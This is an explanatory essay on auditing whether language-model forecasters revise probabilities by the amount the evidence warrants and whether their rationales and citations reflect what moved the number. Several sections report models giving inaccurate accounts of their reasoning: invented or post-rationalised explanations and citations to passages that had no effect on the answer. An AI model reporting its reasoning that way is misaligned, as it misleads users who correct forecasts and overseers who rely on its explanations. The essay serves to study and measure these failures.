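# Do language models revise probabilities faithfully when they must cite evidence? How to test it

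## What it means to revise a probability faithfully and cite the evidence

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, can estimate the probability of a future event, and researchers have built forecasting systems that use this ability. A typical system fetches news articles, adds them to the model's prompt and requests a probability, often with a written explanation that cites the articles. When more news comes in, the system requests a new estimate. A reader can then see the old estimate, the new evidence, the new estimate and the stated reasons for the change. The model generates those reasons as text, just as it generates the number, and nothing in that process guarantees that they describe how it arrived at the number.

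Take a model that puts the chance of a strike at a certain port before the end of the year at 30%. It then reads three news articles. One covers the dockworkers' vote to authorise a strike. Another is a profile of the union's president and recalls the strike she led ten years ago. The last is about a mediator whom the union and the employer have both accepted. The model now answers 45%, and explains the rise in a short paragraph that cites the vote article and the profile. The mediator does not come up. (The dispute is fictional, and so are the frequencies below, which real news almost never supplies.)

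### Odds, evidence and scores

The 30% is the earlier estimate, or *prior*, and the 45% is the revised estimate, or *posterior*. They are easier to compare as *odds*, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. At 30% the odds of a strike are 0.30/0.70, or 3 to 7. At 45% they are 0.45/0.55, or 9 to 11. On this scale Bayes' theorem, the rule of probability theory for learning from evidence, is a single multiplication:

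$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{likelihood ratio} \times \text{prior odds}$$

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if the event will happen than if it will not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) illustrates it with American mortality in 2000. That year, 57% of the people who died were 75 or older, compared with 5.6% of those who survived. Learning that a randomly chosen American was that old multiplies the odds that the person died by about ten, which raises the probability from 0.9% to 8.2%.

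Now the port. Suppose that 70% of past disputes that ended in a strike had seen such a vote by this stage, and 20% of those that ended in a settlement. The vote then has a likelihood ratio of 3.5 and lifts the odds from 3/7 to 1.5, which is a probability of 60%. Suppose also that the parties had accepted a mediator in 40% of the disputes that ended in a strike and in 60% of those that settled. That ratio is two thirds, and it brings the odds back down to 1, or 50%. The old strike has a ratio of 1 if the 30% already took the union's history into account: evidence, on the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, is always evidence relative to what one believed before. So the three articles together warrant 50%, and the model stopped at 45%. (Multiplying the ratios like this assumes that, among disputes that end the same way, a vote makes mediation neither more nor less common. Articles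 about one event often break that assumption.)

Taking the logarithm of the odds turns the multiplication into addition. In natural logarithms, the vote adds about 1.25 and the mediator subtracts about 0.4, so the *log odds* should have risen by about 0.85, but they rose by 0.65.

Once the year is over, we can also judge the probability by the outcome, though a single case tells us very little. A forecaster is *calibrated* if events to which it gives probability p happen in a share p of cases. For example, of all the disputes in which a calibrated model gives a 45% chance of a strike, 45% end in one. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tested Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model trained for forecasting, and found it overconfident when it gave high probabilities. Answers to which it gave a 93% chance of being right were right 70% of the time.

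The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 or 0, so lower scores are better. If the strike happens, the revised 45% scores (0.45 − 1)², or about 0.30, compared with 0.49 for the earlier 30%. If there is no strike, 45% scores about 0.20, compared with 0.09 for 30%, so a revision that the evidence fully justified can still make the score worse. Brier (1950) proposed the score for weather forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* and summed over both outcomes, rain and no rain. His version runs from 0 to 2 and gives twice these figures, so scores from different papers are directly comparable only if they use the same version.

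A forecaster gets the lowest expected score by stating the probability that the evidence supports, but small errors raise the expected score only slightly. If the evidence supports 50% and the model says 45%, its expected score is worse by 0.05², or 0.0025, while the outcome of any one question shifts the comparison by about 0.05 either way. It would take about 1,600 independent questions of this kind for the average difference to be two standard errors from zero, so outcomes alone are a slow way to find out that a model revises its probabilities too little.

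### Five questions about one answer

An auditor who wants to know whether the answer of 45% is a faithful revision has five things to ask.

1. Did the number move as far as the evidence warrants?
2. Does the rationale name what moved it?
3. Does each cited passage support the claim it is attached to?
4. Did the model use that passage?
5. Are the model's numbers calibrated over many cases?

Tests of a revised probability and its citations require different materials. A reader can check whether a passage supports a claim using only the transcript and the articles. To learn whether the model used the passage, a researcher has to change the prompt and run the model again. Measuring calibration requires many questions with known outcomes, and judging whether the probability moved by the right amount requires a standard from outside the model.

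In the port example, that standard is a set of made-up frequencies. With real news, an auditor needs a substitute. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) uses the movement of a human forecasting crowd, on the ground that the crowd's shifts track new evidence even when its probabilities are off. The auditor also has to decide which evidence counts. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three probabilities: the one that everything published by a given date would support, the one that the articles actually fetched would support, and the one that the model reports. Suppose the fetched articles support 50%, the model reports 45%, and a fourth article, which the system never fetched, would have raised the supported figure to 65%. *AlphaBet* calls the difference between 65% and 50% an information gap, and the difference between 50% and 45% a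 reporting gap. A test of faithful revision measures the reporting gap, which better search would not close.

The *rationale* is the model's written reasoning for the revised estimate, including any visible chain of thought, the working that a model writes out before it answers. Here it is the paragraph about the vote and the old strike. It is faithful if it names what moved the estimate. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, contrast this with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They argue that human judges should have no part in testing faithfulness, since someone who could already see how the model reached its answer would not need the explanation. Because every explanation leaves something out, they expect none to be perfectly faithful and want faithfulness measured by degree. Nobody can observe the model's decision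 process directly, so every test is a proxy that relies on assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that conclusions about faithfulness can vary from one task or model to the next. One fairly direct proxy is to ask the model which document mattered most and then remove the documents one at a time. Using this test, *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, picked the right document on 26% of 200 questions.

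With citations there are two properties to keep apart. *Citation correctness* means that the cited passage supports the statement, and *citation faithfulness* means that the model relied on the passage when it produced the statement. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, drew this distinction for systems that retrieve documents before answering. Their example is a model that answers "Berlin" when asked for the capital of Germany and cites a document in which that very sentence occurs. The model may have taken the answer from the document. It may equally have known the answer from training and then looked for a document that agreed, which they call *post-rationalisation*. The output is identical in both cases. (Their formal definition makes correctness a condition of faithfulness. Keeping to reliance alone leaves room for a passage that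 the model used and then misreported.)

### How the answers come apart

If disputes with three recent press articles end in a strike 45% of the time, a model that picked up this pattern in training could in effect count the articles, answer 45%, and then write a paragraph about the vote because explanations of strike forecasts usually read like that. Its probabilities would be calibrated even though its explanation was invented. Sarfati and colleagues give some reason to take this possibility seriously. When they forced a larger model of the same family to answer without reasoning first, it stated nearly the same confidence as it did after reasoning, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across the questions in their main test set. The model had the same prompt in both conditions, so the articles may well have shaped its stated confidence, but the result casts doubt on whether the written reasoning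 did.

A citation can be accurate even if the cited passage had no influence on the answer. The profile of the union's president correctly reports that the union went on strike ten years ago. But suppose an auditor deletes the profile, reruns the model several times, and keeps getting 45%. Then the profile had no detectable effect on the probability. Khan and Bhuyan (2026) found a similar case in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. Asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, a model named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. When they pasted four words of the model's answer into the plot summary of a Batman television episode, the citation moved to that summary, although the Ledger article was still in the prompt. Citations moved this way for roughly one in seven cited sentences on questions drawn from Wikipedia, and for about 3% on a set drawn from the wider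 web. The model was small, with seven billion parameters, but Wallat and colleagues had earlier put the share of unfaithful citations at up to 57% in a much larger one.

In the opposite failure, the model uses a passage, but the passage does not support the claim it is cited for. Suppose the vote article did raise the model's estimate, but the rationale cites it for the claim that 90% of members voted in favour, when the article gives 70%.

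A rationale can also be honest about a bad revision. Sarfati and colleagues slipped one fabricated, misleading article into each of 489 forecasting prompts. On 81% of the questions the model adopted the false evidence and openly cited it. A reader would have learned exactly what moved the forecast, and the forecast should not have moved that far, since the model gave weight to any plausible article whatever its quality. (Removing genuine articles gave a less reassuring picture, with some forecasts shifting while the reasoning stayed the same.)

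Calibration alone doesn't show whether a model revised its probability by the right amount. Suppose the model multiplies its odds by exactly the warranted 7/3, but starts at 30% on a class of disputes of which only 10% end in a strike. It goes to 50%, whereas the same evidence applied to the true starting rate gives 21%. The update is the right size, but the resulting probability is badly calibrated. Brier considers a forecaster with no skill at telling one day from the next who gives a 30% chance of rain on each of ten days, three of which turn out wet. The forecasts match the observed frequency exactly, even though the forecaster has not responded to any evidence.

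### What "belief" means here

Speaking of a model's prior suggests that the model holds an opinion and then reports it. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) examined that idea and concluded that inner degrees of confidence in such models are plausible but unproven. It also casts doubt on three ways of measuring them. The first is to ask the model for a number, which is how the 45% was obtained, but the model chooses its words partly at random, so another run might have given 40%. The second is to ask "will there be a strike?" a hundred times and count the answers. The third is to read off the probability that the model assigns to the word "True" after the statement that a strike will happen, though it is unclear how a probability for a word translates into confidence in a claim.

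Another problem with counting answers is that the result depends on temperature, a setting chosen by the user that controls how random the sampling is. If the model answers "yes" 45% of the time at temperature 1, then at 0.5 its log odds double and it answers "yes" 40% of the time. Near zero it answers "no" every time. Keeling and Street suggest that the temperature used in training, typically 1, is the least arbitrary choice. At the very least, an auditor has to use the same method and settings before and after the model reads the articles, or differences in measurement may account for part of the change in probability.

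A model's "belief", then, can mean only what the model states or what someone can infer from it, and the two may differ. Sarfati and colleagues trained a small classifier on their forecasting model's internal activations to estimate whether the model's answer would prove correct. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 4.4 percentage points for the classifier and 9.3 for the model's stated confidence.

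### Why an accurate number is not enough

Accurate probabilities are enough for some purposes. Someone who places small bets on thousands of questions loses nothing if the explanations are invented, as long as the probabilities are good. Explanations can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, because a sensible-looking explanation would signal a correct answer, but they would learn nothing about how the system works. Jacovi and Goldberg also describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. In that case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome.

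A reader who wants to correct the forecast is in the judge's position. Suppose she learns that the union has annulled the vote. The explanation attributes the rise to the vote, so she removes its effect by dividing the odds of 9 to 11 by 3.5, and gets 19%. If the model was only counting articles, she has removed an effect that the vote never had on the forecast. Suppose instead that she has read about the mediator elsewhere and the explanation doesn't mention him. She multiplies the odds by two thirds and gets 35%. If the mediator article had already lowered the model's probability, she has counted it twice, and she could not have detected this from the model's record of past accuracy, however good.

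## Measuring the revision and the size the evidence warrants

An auditor of the port forecast needs to know whether the gap between its two probabilities, 30% and 45%, is the right size. A different prompt could have moved either number by several points, so the auditor has to decide how to ask for the probabilities before working out how large a gap the articles justified.

### Getting two comparable estimates

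The obvious procedure is to ask for a probability, add the articles and ask again in the same conversation. The model then processes its own 30% along with the articles. The auditor can instead open two fresh conversations, one with the question alone and one with the question and the articles, so the second contains no earlier number. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) measured how seeing its earlier answer affects Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. The model chose between two latitudes for a city, was told what another (fictitious) model had answered and how accurate that model was, and chose again. It changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when the transcript still showed its first choice, and in 32.5% when that choice was replaced with "xx".

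Requesting each forecast in a fresh conversation measures how the model responds to the articles. An auditor of a forecasting system that keeps the old number in the prompt also needs to request the forecasts in a single conversation, to measure what its users get. The difference between the two results is the effect of showing the model its old number.

Other questions in the same conversation can also affect the revised estimate. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) told models that a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse, and asked for the probability that the man is the doctor. They then revealed that one of the two had recently performed surgery and asked again. They also asked what percentage of doctors and of nurses perform surgery. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered the percentage question first,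 all 210 of its revised estimates were exactly 100%. When it answered that question last, the median revised estimate was 95%. So an auditor who wants the model's opinion of the evidence should ask for it in a separate conversation, or at least after both estimates.

Instead of asking for a percentage, the auditor can read off the probabilities that the model assigns to "yes" and "no" as the next word. This avoids rounding, but someone has to choose how to scale the probabilities. Gemma's raw token probabilities were overconfident, so Kumaran and colleagues divided the scores behind them by 3.3, the value that best matched confidence to accuracy in a separate calibration step. With two possible answers, that division also shrinks every change in log odds by a factor of 3.3. The same model's revision could therefore measure twice the warranted size before the division and about 0.6 times that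 size after it.

Stated percentages have the opposite problem because models favour round numbers. Suppose a minor article with a likelihood ratio of 1.1 arrives while the port forecast stands at 30%. The warranted answer is 32%, but a model that answers in multiples of five will repeat 30% and appear to have ignored the article. In *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026), models estimated how likely a statement about a scene was, then did so again in a separate call with one added sentence that made the statement more or less likely. Two small local models, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, gave the same number both times for 16% to 29% of the added sentences.

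Jhang also tried asking for five weighted estimates and averaging them. For OLMo-2, unchanged answers fell from 29% to about 1%, but moves in the wrong direction rose from about 16% to 40%, and the average movement in the right direction shrank by two thirds. The finer scale had replaced many of the unchanged answers with noise. The harm was much smaller for larger models, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed no clear loss of movement.

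Answers near 0% and 100% need particular care. With a direct question, between a quarter and two fifths of the answers in Jhang's three main configurations were at most 5% or at least 95%. A model that starts at 100% cannot go up, whatever it reads, and the log odds of its answer are infinite. Even at 1%, rounding can distort the measured revision, because a step from 1% to 2% is a larger movement in log odds than the port model's step from 30% to 45%.

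The wording of the evidence must also stay fixed. When Jhang introduced the same sentence with "Someone said that" instead of presenting it as something learned, probabilities moved less in most configurations. Some of that reduction is appropriate, since a sensible reader discounts hearsay, but the share of moves in the wrong direction also rose in all seven configurations where Jhang compares it.

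### The noise floor

Some of the 15 points between 30% and 45% may be chance. Jhang put the same question twice to each of the three main configurations, and the two answers differed on average by 9.6 points for Qwen3-8B, 7.7 for OLMo-2-7B and 2.3 for OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol. Forecasts from retrieved news vary too. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) ran a forecaster built on a 7-billion-parameter model twice on the same 500 questions, changing only the random seed. The forecasts differed by 6 points on average, and 12% of them crossed from one side of 50% to the other, although each was already the median of five samples. (The model also wrote the search queries, so the two runs may have retrieved different articles.)

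If the errors are roughly normal, an average gap of 6 points between two runs means a standard deviation of about 5 points for a single run and 7.5 for the difference between a "before" and an "after" run. A revision of 15 points is then only two standard deviations from zero. Averaging ten "before" runs and ten "after" runs reduces the standard deviation of the difference to about 2.4 points, which is enough to distinguish a revision of 15 points from one of 26.

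Repeating an identical prompt measures only sampling randomness. Adding any text may shift the answer, so a better control adds text without evidence. Kumaran and colleagues included a condition in which the prompt mentioned the other model but hid its answer. Any change in the answer in that condition came from sampling and sensitivity to the altered prompt.

### The ratio of observed to warranted movement

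The warranted estimate of 50% for the port came from multiplying separate likelihood ratios for the vote and the mediator. Suppose the auditor instead counts how often the two occurred together, and finds both a vote and an accepted mediator in 30% of the disputes that ended in a strike and 10% of those that settled. These percentages are compatible with the separate frequencies for votes and mediators, but they give a likelihood ratio of 3 instead of 7/3. The prior odds of 3/7 then become 9/7, a probability of 56%.

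The model's 45% corresponds to odds of 9/11. Dividing those by the earlier odds of 3/7 gives 1.9, so the model responded as if the articles were 1.9 times as probable before a strike as before a settlement. In log odds, its share of the warranted movement is

$$\frac{\log 1.9}{\log 3} \approx \frac{0.65}{1.10} \approx 0.59$$

A share of 100% means the model moved as far as the evidence warrants. A share between 0% and 100% is an under-reaction, a share above 100% is an over-reaction, and a negative share is a move in the wrong direction. With the old likelihood ratio of 7/3, the same answer would have had a share of 76%. Noise in the model's answer affects the share just as much. An answer of 40% would have given a share of 40%, and an answer of 50% a share of 77%.

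Percentage points would have worked nearly as well here (15 out of 26.25 is 57%), but they mislead near the ends of the scale, where a forecast has little room to move in one direction. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) gives an example from estimates of patients' risk of needing ventilation. In percentage points, signs of deterioration moved the models' estimates more than matched signs of improvement did, whether the evidence was weak, moderate or strong. Unequal room on the scale explained part of the difference when the evidence was weak. When the evidence was moderate or strong, the models still reacted more to signs of deterioration after the estimates were corrected for unequal room.

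The share also becomes useless when the evidence is very weak. An adviser who is right half the time has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the warranted movement is zero and the auditor would have to divide by zero. The auditor can instead collect many cases, plot observed movement against warranted movement, and use the slope of a fitted line in place of the share.

A single share can combine two errors, one in the weight a model gives its prior and one in its response to the evidence. Bayes' theorem adds the log likelihood ratio to the full prior log odds, so the prior has a weight of 1. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated that weight for nine models on arithmetic questions and found values between 0.20 and 0.65. If the port model gives its prior a weight of 0.65, its log odds move from −0.85 to −0.55, or from 30% to about 37%, before the articles have any effect.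 The articles then account for only 0.35 of the 0.65 change in its log odds, and its response to them is 32% of what it should be. To separate the two errors, an auditor needs to use questions with different priors and regress the revised log odds on both the prior log odds and the log likelihood ratio.

### Four standards for the warranted update

All of this requires a likelihood ratio, which a label for direction alone can't provide. All 15 configurations in Jhang's main tests moved the right way on average, by 16 to 29 points, but the labels show only whether a sentence strengthens or weakens the statement, so Jhang does not claim that the models moved too little or too much. Four standards do provide a size, and the port model's 45% scores very differently under them when the inputs are invented but ordinary.

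| Standard | Supposed input | Likelihood ratio | Warranted estimate | Share of movement made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Bayes | The combination occurs in 30% of strikes and 10% of settlements | 3 | 56% | 59% |
| Human crowd | Forecasters go from 35% to 55% | 2.3 | 49% | 79% |
| Model's own likelihoods | The model puts those frequencies at 42% and 21% | 2 | 46% | 93% |
| Outcome | The dispute ends in a strike, or it does not | None from one case | None from one case | None from one case |

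*Exact Bayes* gives an indisputable benchmark when the experimenter controls the probabilities. In one game described below, an opponent of the first type plays action A 28% of the time and an opponent of the second type 63% of the time, so each A multiplies the odds of the second type by 2.25. When the unknown is itself a rate, the warranted shift also depends on how many observations the belief rests on, as *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) works out. Such tasks can show that a model under-reacts to a stated probability, but not how it treats a newspaper article, where most of the difficulty is in deciding the likelihood ratio.

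A *human crowd* can provide the reference for real news. The auditor should compare shifts in log odds, since the crowd may have started from a different probability, as it does in the table. But a crowd reads more than the articles in the prompt, and it may have heard of the vote days before the article appeared. People also don't reliably follow Bayes' theorem, so a model that matches a crowd matches its errors too. In *Fooling Yourself* (2026), human subjects received signals that should each have moved their log odds by 0.4055, a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Their previous beliefs drifted back towards 50%, and they over-reacted to the informative signals, especially those that confirmed what they already thought.

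The *model's own likelihood judgments* need no outside data. The auditor asks how common the evidence would be if the event were going to happen and if it were not, and computes the posterior from the answers. This tests coherence. In the table, the model does almost exactly what its own opinion of the articles requires, and its error is that it thinks too little of them. Conversely, a model with absurd likelihoods could pass. Vitali and Banaji applied this standard to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and found revised estimates close to the computed ones, but they ran into a practical problem. In at least 99% of trials the models put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly 0%, which makes the likelihood ratio infinite, and by that standard even 99.9% falls infinitely short. (Some forecasting systems use likelihood ratings to compute the forecast itself, and *Agentic Forecasting with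 Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) includes a discount for pieces of evidence that overlap.)

*Outcomes* are the only standard that no one has to estimate, but a single outcome is not enough to distinguish a justified revision from a bad one, as the Brier scores for the port showed. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) adds up how far a model's log odds move towards what turned out to be true, but cautions that a large total can come from good use of evidence or from indiscriminate over-reaction. A model that already gives the true answer 90% can gain at most 10 percentage points, so ranking models by points gained penalises those that started well. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) proves a bound of this kind. It also reports that the same models, on the same questions, appeared about four times as responsive when the evidence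 was prepared with knowledge of the outcome.

Outcomes can still reveal the size of the error over many questions. If a model has calibrated priors and always makes 59% of the warranted movement, a logistic regression of the outcomes on its prior log odds and its movements should give the movements a coefficient of about 1.7, or 1/0.59. The number of questions needed is again the obstacle, but larger errors require fewer. If the warranted estimate in the port example were 56% instead of 50%, the number of similar questions needed would fall from 1,600 to about 310.

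### The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, turned the third standard, the model's own likelihoods, into a single score. Their test uses short texts in which a speaker reveals a preference. The model reads "My favourite author is", and its probabilities for "Jane Austen" and "William Shakespeare" as continuations give the prior odds. With the sentence "I prefer reading social observers" placed in front, the same two probabilities give the posterior odds. For the likelihoods the order is reversed: the text names the author first, and the researchers record how probable the model finds the sentence about social observers. Each measurement uses a separate instance of the model. For evidence *x* and rival answers *c*₁ and *c*₂, the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation, across all cases,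 between the expected and the observed movement:

$$\text{BCC} = \operatorname{Corr}\left(\log\frac{P(x\mid c_1)}{P(x\mid c_2)},\;\; \log\frac{P(c_1\mid x)}{P(c_2\mid x)} - \log\frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)}\right)$$

GPT-4o generated the material in ten categories, which yielded 6,460 combinations, each with a pair of answers, a piece of evidence and a preceding conversation. The models came from five families (GPT-2, Pythia, Falcon 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5) and had at most about 15 billion parameters. They had only been pre-trained, without the later training that turns a model into an assistant. The coefficient rose from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.74 for the largest Qwen, and it correlated at 0.91 with the logarithm of model size. Imran and colleagues conclude that larger models update more consistently with Bayes' theorem.

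They chose a correlation for a good reason. They had first tried the mean squared difference between expected and observed movements, and found that a model which assigns equal probability to every word gets a perfect score, because it expects no movement and makes none. But a correlation ignores scale. Take a model that always moves a tenth of the right distance, so that its observed movement is 0.1*X* whenever the expected movement is *X*. Then

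$$\operatorname{Corr}(X,\,0.1X) = \frac{0.1\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(X)}\cdot 0.1\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(X)}} = 1$$

On the port question, this model would go from 30% to 32% when the evidence warrants 56%, yet its coefficient would be perfect. A model that over-reacts tenfold would also have a perfect coefficient.

The slope of the fitted line does reflect scale, and Imran and colleagues report it too. It was below 1 for every model they tested, and between 0.30 and 0.48 for the smallest and largest models in each family. They describe this as under-updating and leave the cause open. A slope of 0.48 may not mean that a model made half the warranted movement, because a fitted slope equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the observed movements' spread to the expected movements' spread. With a correlation of 0.74, the largest Qwen model would have had a slope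 of only 0.74 even if the two spreads had been equal. Errors in the measured likelihoods also flatten the line. The slopes were lowest for the least probable evidence sentences, which could reflect poor measurement, under-updating or both.

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) extended the coefficient to two kinds of belief and tracked the slope alongside it. Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B played a repeated two-action game, a form of poker, and The Chameleon, in which players try to identify who among them does not know a secret word. After each move, the researchers obtained a *verbal* belief by asking the model about the hidden fact, such as the opponent's type, and an *internal* belief from a linear classifier trained to predict that fact from the model's activations. In the two-action game, the expected movement was exact because it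 came from the opponent's known probabilities. In the other two games, it came from a language model's probabilities for the observed bet or clue, so those results test consistency among models.

Early on, the internal beliefs followed Bayes' theorem much more closely than the verbal ones did. The coefficient for the internal beliefs then fell to less than half its initial value by the tenth round of the two-action game and by the third turn of the others. The slope, unlike the coefficient, shows whether the updates were the right size. For Llama's internal beliefs in the two-action game, the slope began near 1, so the first updates were about the right size, and it dropped below 1 as the game went on. Sobotka and colleagues interpret this as a growing under-reaction to new evidence, since the later updates became too small but still went in the right direction.

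## Testing whether the model stays too close to the earlier number

The port model moved from 30% to 45% when the articles warranted 56%. An auditor who finds a small revision like this has to find out why it is small. The model may have anchored, meaning that seeing the 30% kept its answer closer to that number than the evidence warranted. But it may instead have underrated the articles, in which case it could have stopped at 45% even if it had never seen the 30%. A small revision can also be correct, if the earlier number rests on a great deal of evidence or already takes the new article into account.

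### EvolveCast: real headlines and a human crowd

*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* tests revision on real news, with a benchmark called EvolveCast. Its yes-or-no questions come from Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, and each has at least 100 individual forecasts. The researchers monitored the comments under each question to find moments when something new had happened. For each comment, they searched for articles from the preceding week and kept the title and headline of the article that best matched it. This produced 1,613 pairs of a question and a news item.

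A model answers each question in two separate prompts. One gives the date on which the question was posted. The other gives the date of the news item and the item itself. The researchers then compare the change between the two answers with the change in the crowd's forecast, and label both changes "up", "down" or "still". They tested three small reasoning models, with 1.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters, which take their training from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and an ordinary counterpart of each. The two larger reasoning models agreed with the crowd's label this often:

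| What the model saw and gave | 7 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One headline, two probabilities | 35% | 34% |
| All headlines so far, two probabilities | 32% | 30% |
| One headline and the crowd's forecast, two probabilities | 31% | 31% |
| One headline, only the direction | 47% | 49% |

The paper concludes that models "often track the correct update direction" but move much too little. The claim about direction is hard to reconcile with these figures. With three possible labels, a random guess agrees with the crowd a third of the time, whatever the mix of labels. The best model agreed 35% of the time, and the ordinary counterparts agreed between 22% and 26% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Asking only for the direction gave better results, but the two larger models then strongly favoured "still". A model that always answered "still" would agree with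 the crowd whenever the crowd did not move, so 49% agreement means little unless the crowd stayed still in clearly fewer than half of the cases.

The answer scale may partly explain the low agreement. The models answered with a whole number from 1 ("extremely unlikely") to 10 ("almost certain"), so one step is worth about ten percentage points. The researchers counted any movement in the crowd's forecast as "up" or "down", even a single percentage point. If the crowd goes from 30% to 33% and the model answers 3 both times, this counts as a disagreement, although the model could hardly have shown such a small change on this scale.

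The evidence that the models moved too little is also weaker than it looks. For stated probabilities, the mean squared difference between a model's shift and the crowd's was between 0.023 and 0.027, a typical gap of about 15 or 16 points. But squaring removes the sign, so if the crowd goes up by 15 points, a model that doesn't move and one that goes up by 30 get the same score. The other measure of size, a squared difference in relative change, has the same defect. All the models ended up further from the crowd after the news than before it, but that could come from too little movement, too much, or noise.

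The human reference raises a further problem, because the researchers transformed it. If the crowd gives a probability *P*, the benchmark uses

$$h = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\ln P - \ln 0.5}{\ln 2}\right)$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns log odds back into a probability. This leaves 50% at 50%, but turns 70% into 62%, 90% into 70% and certainty into 73%. Suppose the crowd goes from 70% to 90% and a model does exactly the same. The model has moved 20 points and the transformed crowd only 8, so the model appears to have over-reacted. At the low end the formula stretches movements a little, and a rise from 10% to 30% becomes 23 points. The direction of a change survives the transformation, so the agreement figures are unaffected. (The paper also describes *P* as the probability of the correct outcome. If that means the outcome that eventually happened, a rise in *h* is a fall in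 the probability of "yes" on every question that resolved "no", and the labels for those questions would need reversing.)

A crowd also reads more than any prompt contains, while the model gets only one headline, chosen for its resemblance to a comment. Agreement with the crowd fell for both of the larger models when they were given every headline since the question opened, although the extra headlines should have reduced this disadvantage. When asked only for the direction, the 7-billion model answered "up" in 278 cases where the crowd had not moved, compared with 221 with a single headline.

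The oddest result came when the prompt included the crowd's forecast. A model that copied that forecast each time, rounded to the nearest step on the scale, would have followed all of the crowd's large moves. Agreement stayed at 31%, so these models failed to stick to the forecast when doing so would have raised agreement.

EvolveCast's main results can't demonstrate anchoring, because the prompt with the headline doesn't include the model's first answer. They show that some small models' forecasts hardly follow those of a human crowd. To test whether a model moves too little, an auditor who reuses the design would need a signed measure, such as the slope from regressing the model's forecast changes on the crowd's, and repeated runs to measure random variation. A third prompt with the later date and no headline would also help, because an approaching deadline can change a forecast on its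 own.

### How much evidence an earlier estimate is worth

Suppose the 30% is a strike rate from the port's own history, and 12 of the next 16 disputes end in a strike. If the 30% came from 10 disputes with 3 strikes, pooling the counts gives 15 strikes in 26 disputes, or 58%. If it came from 100 disputes with 30 strikes, the result is 42 in 116, or 36%. The starting number and the new evidence are the same in both cases, but the forecaster should barely change the estimate in the second.

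*Same Answer, Different Future* separates these two properties of a belief. Its *content* is what it predicts now, and its *weight* is the number of new observations that the prediction is worth. To measure the weight, the researchers show a model some old coin tosses, add *m* new ones, and ask for an estimate of the chance of heads. They vary the proportion of heads among the old tosses (π) and among the new ones (κ), and fit

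$$p = c + a\,\pi + S\,\kappa, \qquad w = m\,\frac{a}{S}$$

Here *a* is how strongly the final answer depends on the old tosses, *S* is how strongly it depends on the new ones, and *w* is the weight. For a Bayesian observer with *n* old tosses and an initial prior worth *w*₀ tosses, *a* is *n*/(*w*₀+*n*+*m*) and *S* is *m*/(*w*₀+*n*+*m*). The denominators cancel, so *w* equals *n*.

The following case has 64 old tosses and 16 new ones. The Bayesian observer starts with all rates equally likely. The model's answers are hypothetical.

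| Heads among 64 old tosses | Heads among 16 new tosses | Bayesian estimate | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 26% | 27% |
| 25% | 75% | 35% | 45% |
| 75% | 25% | 65% | 55% |
| 75% | 75% | 74% | 73% |

Changing the old tosses from 25% to 75% heads raises the model's answer by 28 points, so *a* is 0.28/0.50, or 0.56. Changing the new tosses in the same way raises it by 18 points, so *S* is 0.36. The weight *w* is 16 × 0.56/0.36, or about 25. This model weights the 64 old tosses as if there were only 25, so it moves too far from its earlier estimate. If a model squeezes all of its answers towards 50%, the simple share of warranted movement will look too small, but *w* is unaffected because it is a ratio.

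The researchers ran this test on nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. If a model gives the 64 old tosses as much weight as fewer than 64 new ones, it moves too far from its earlier estimate. If it gives them more weight than that, it stays too close. When the models saw the old tosses written out one by one, they gave them as much weight as 20 to 53 new tosses, so every model erred in the direction opposite to anchoring. The 397-billion-parameter model came no closer to 64 than the smallest models. When the models saw only a summary of the counts, the weights ranged from 9 to 151.

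The weight Qwen3-32B gave the summary also depended on the wording of the question. It was 128 when the question was how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses, and 42 when the question was the probability of heads on the next toss. An auditor who had used only one of these questions would have concluded that the model revised its estimates too little or too much, depending on which question it was.

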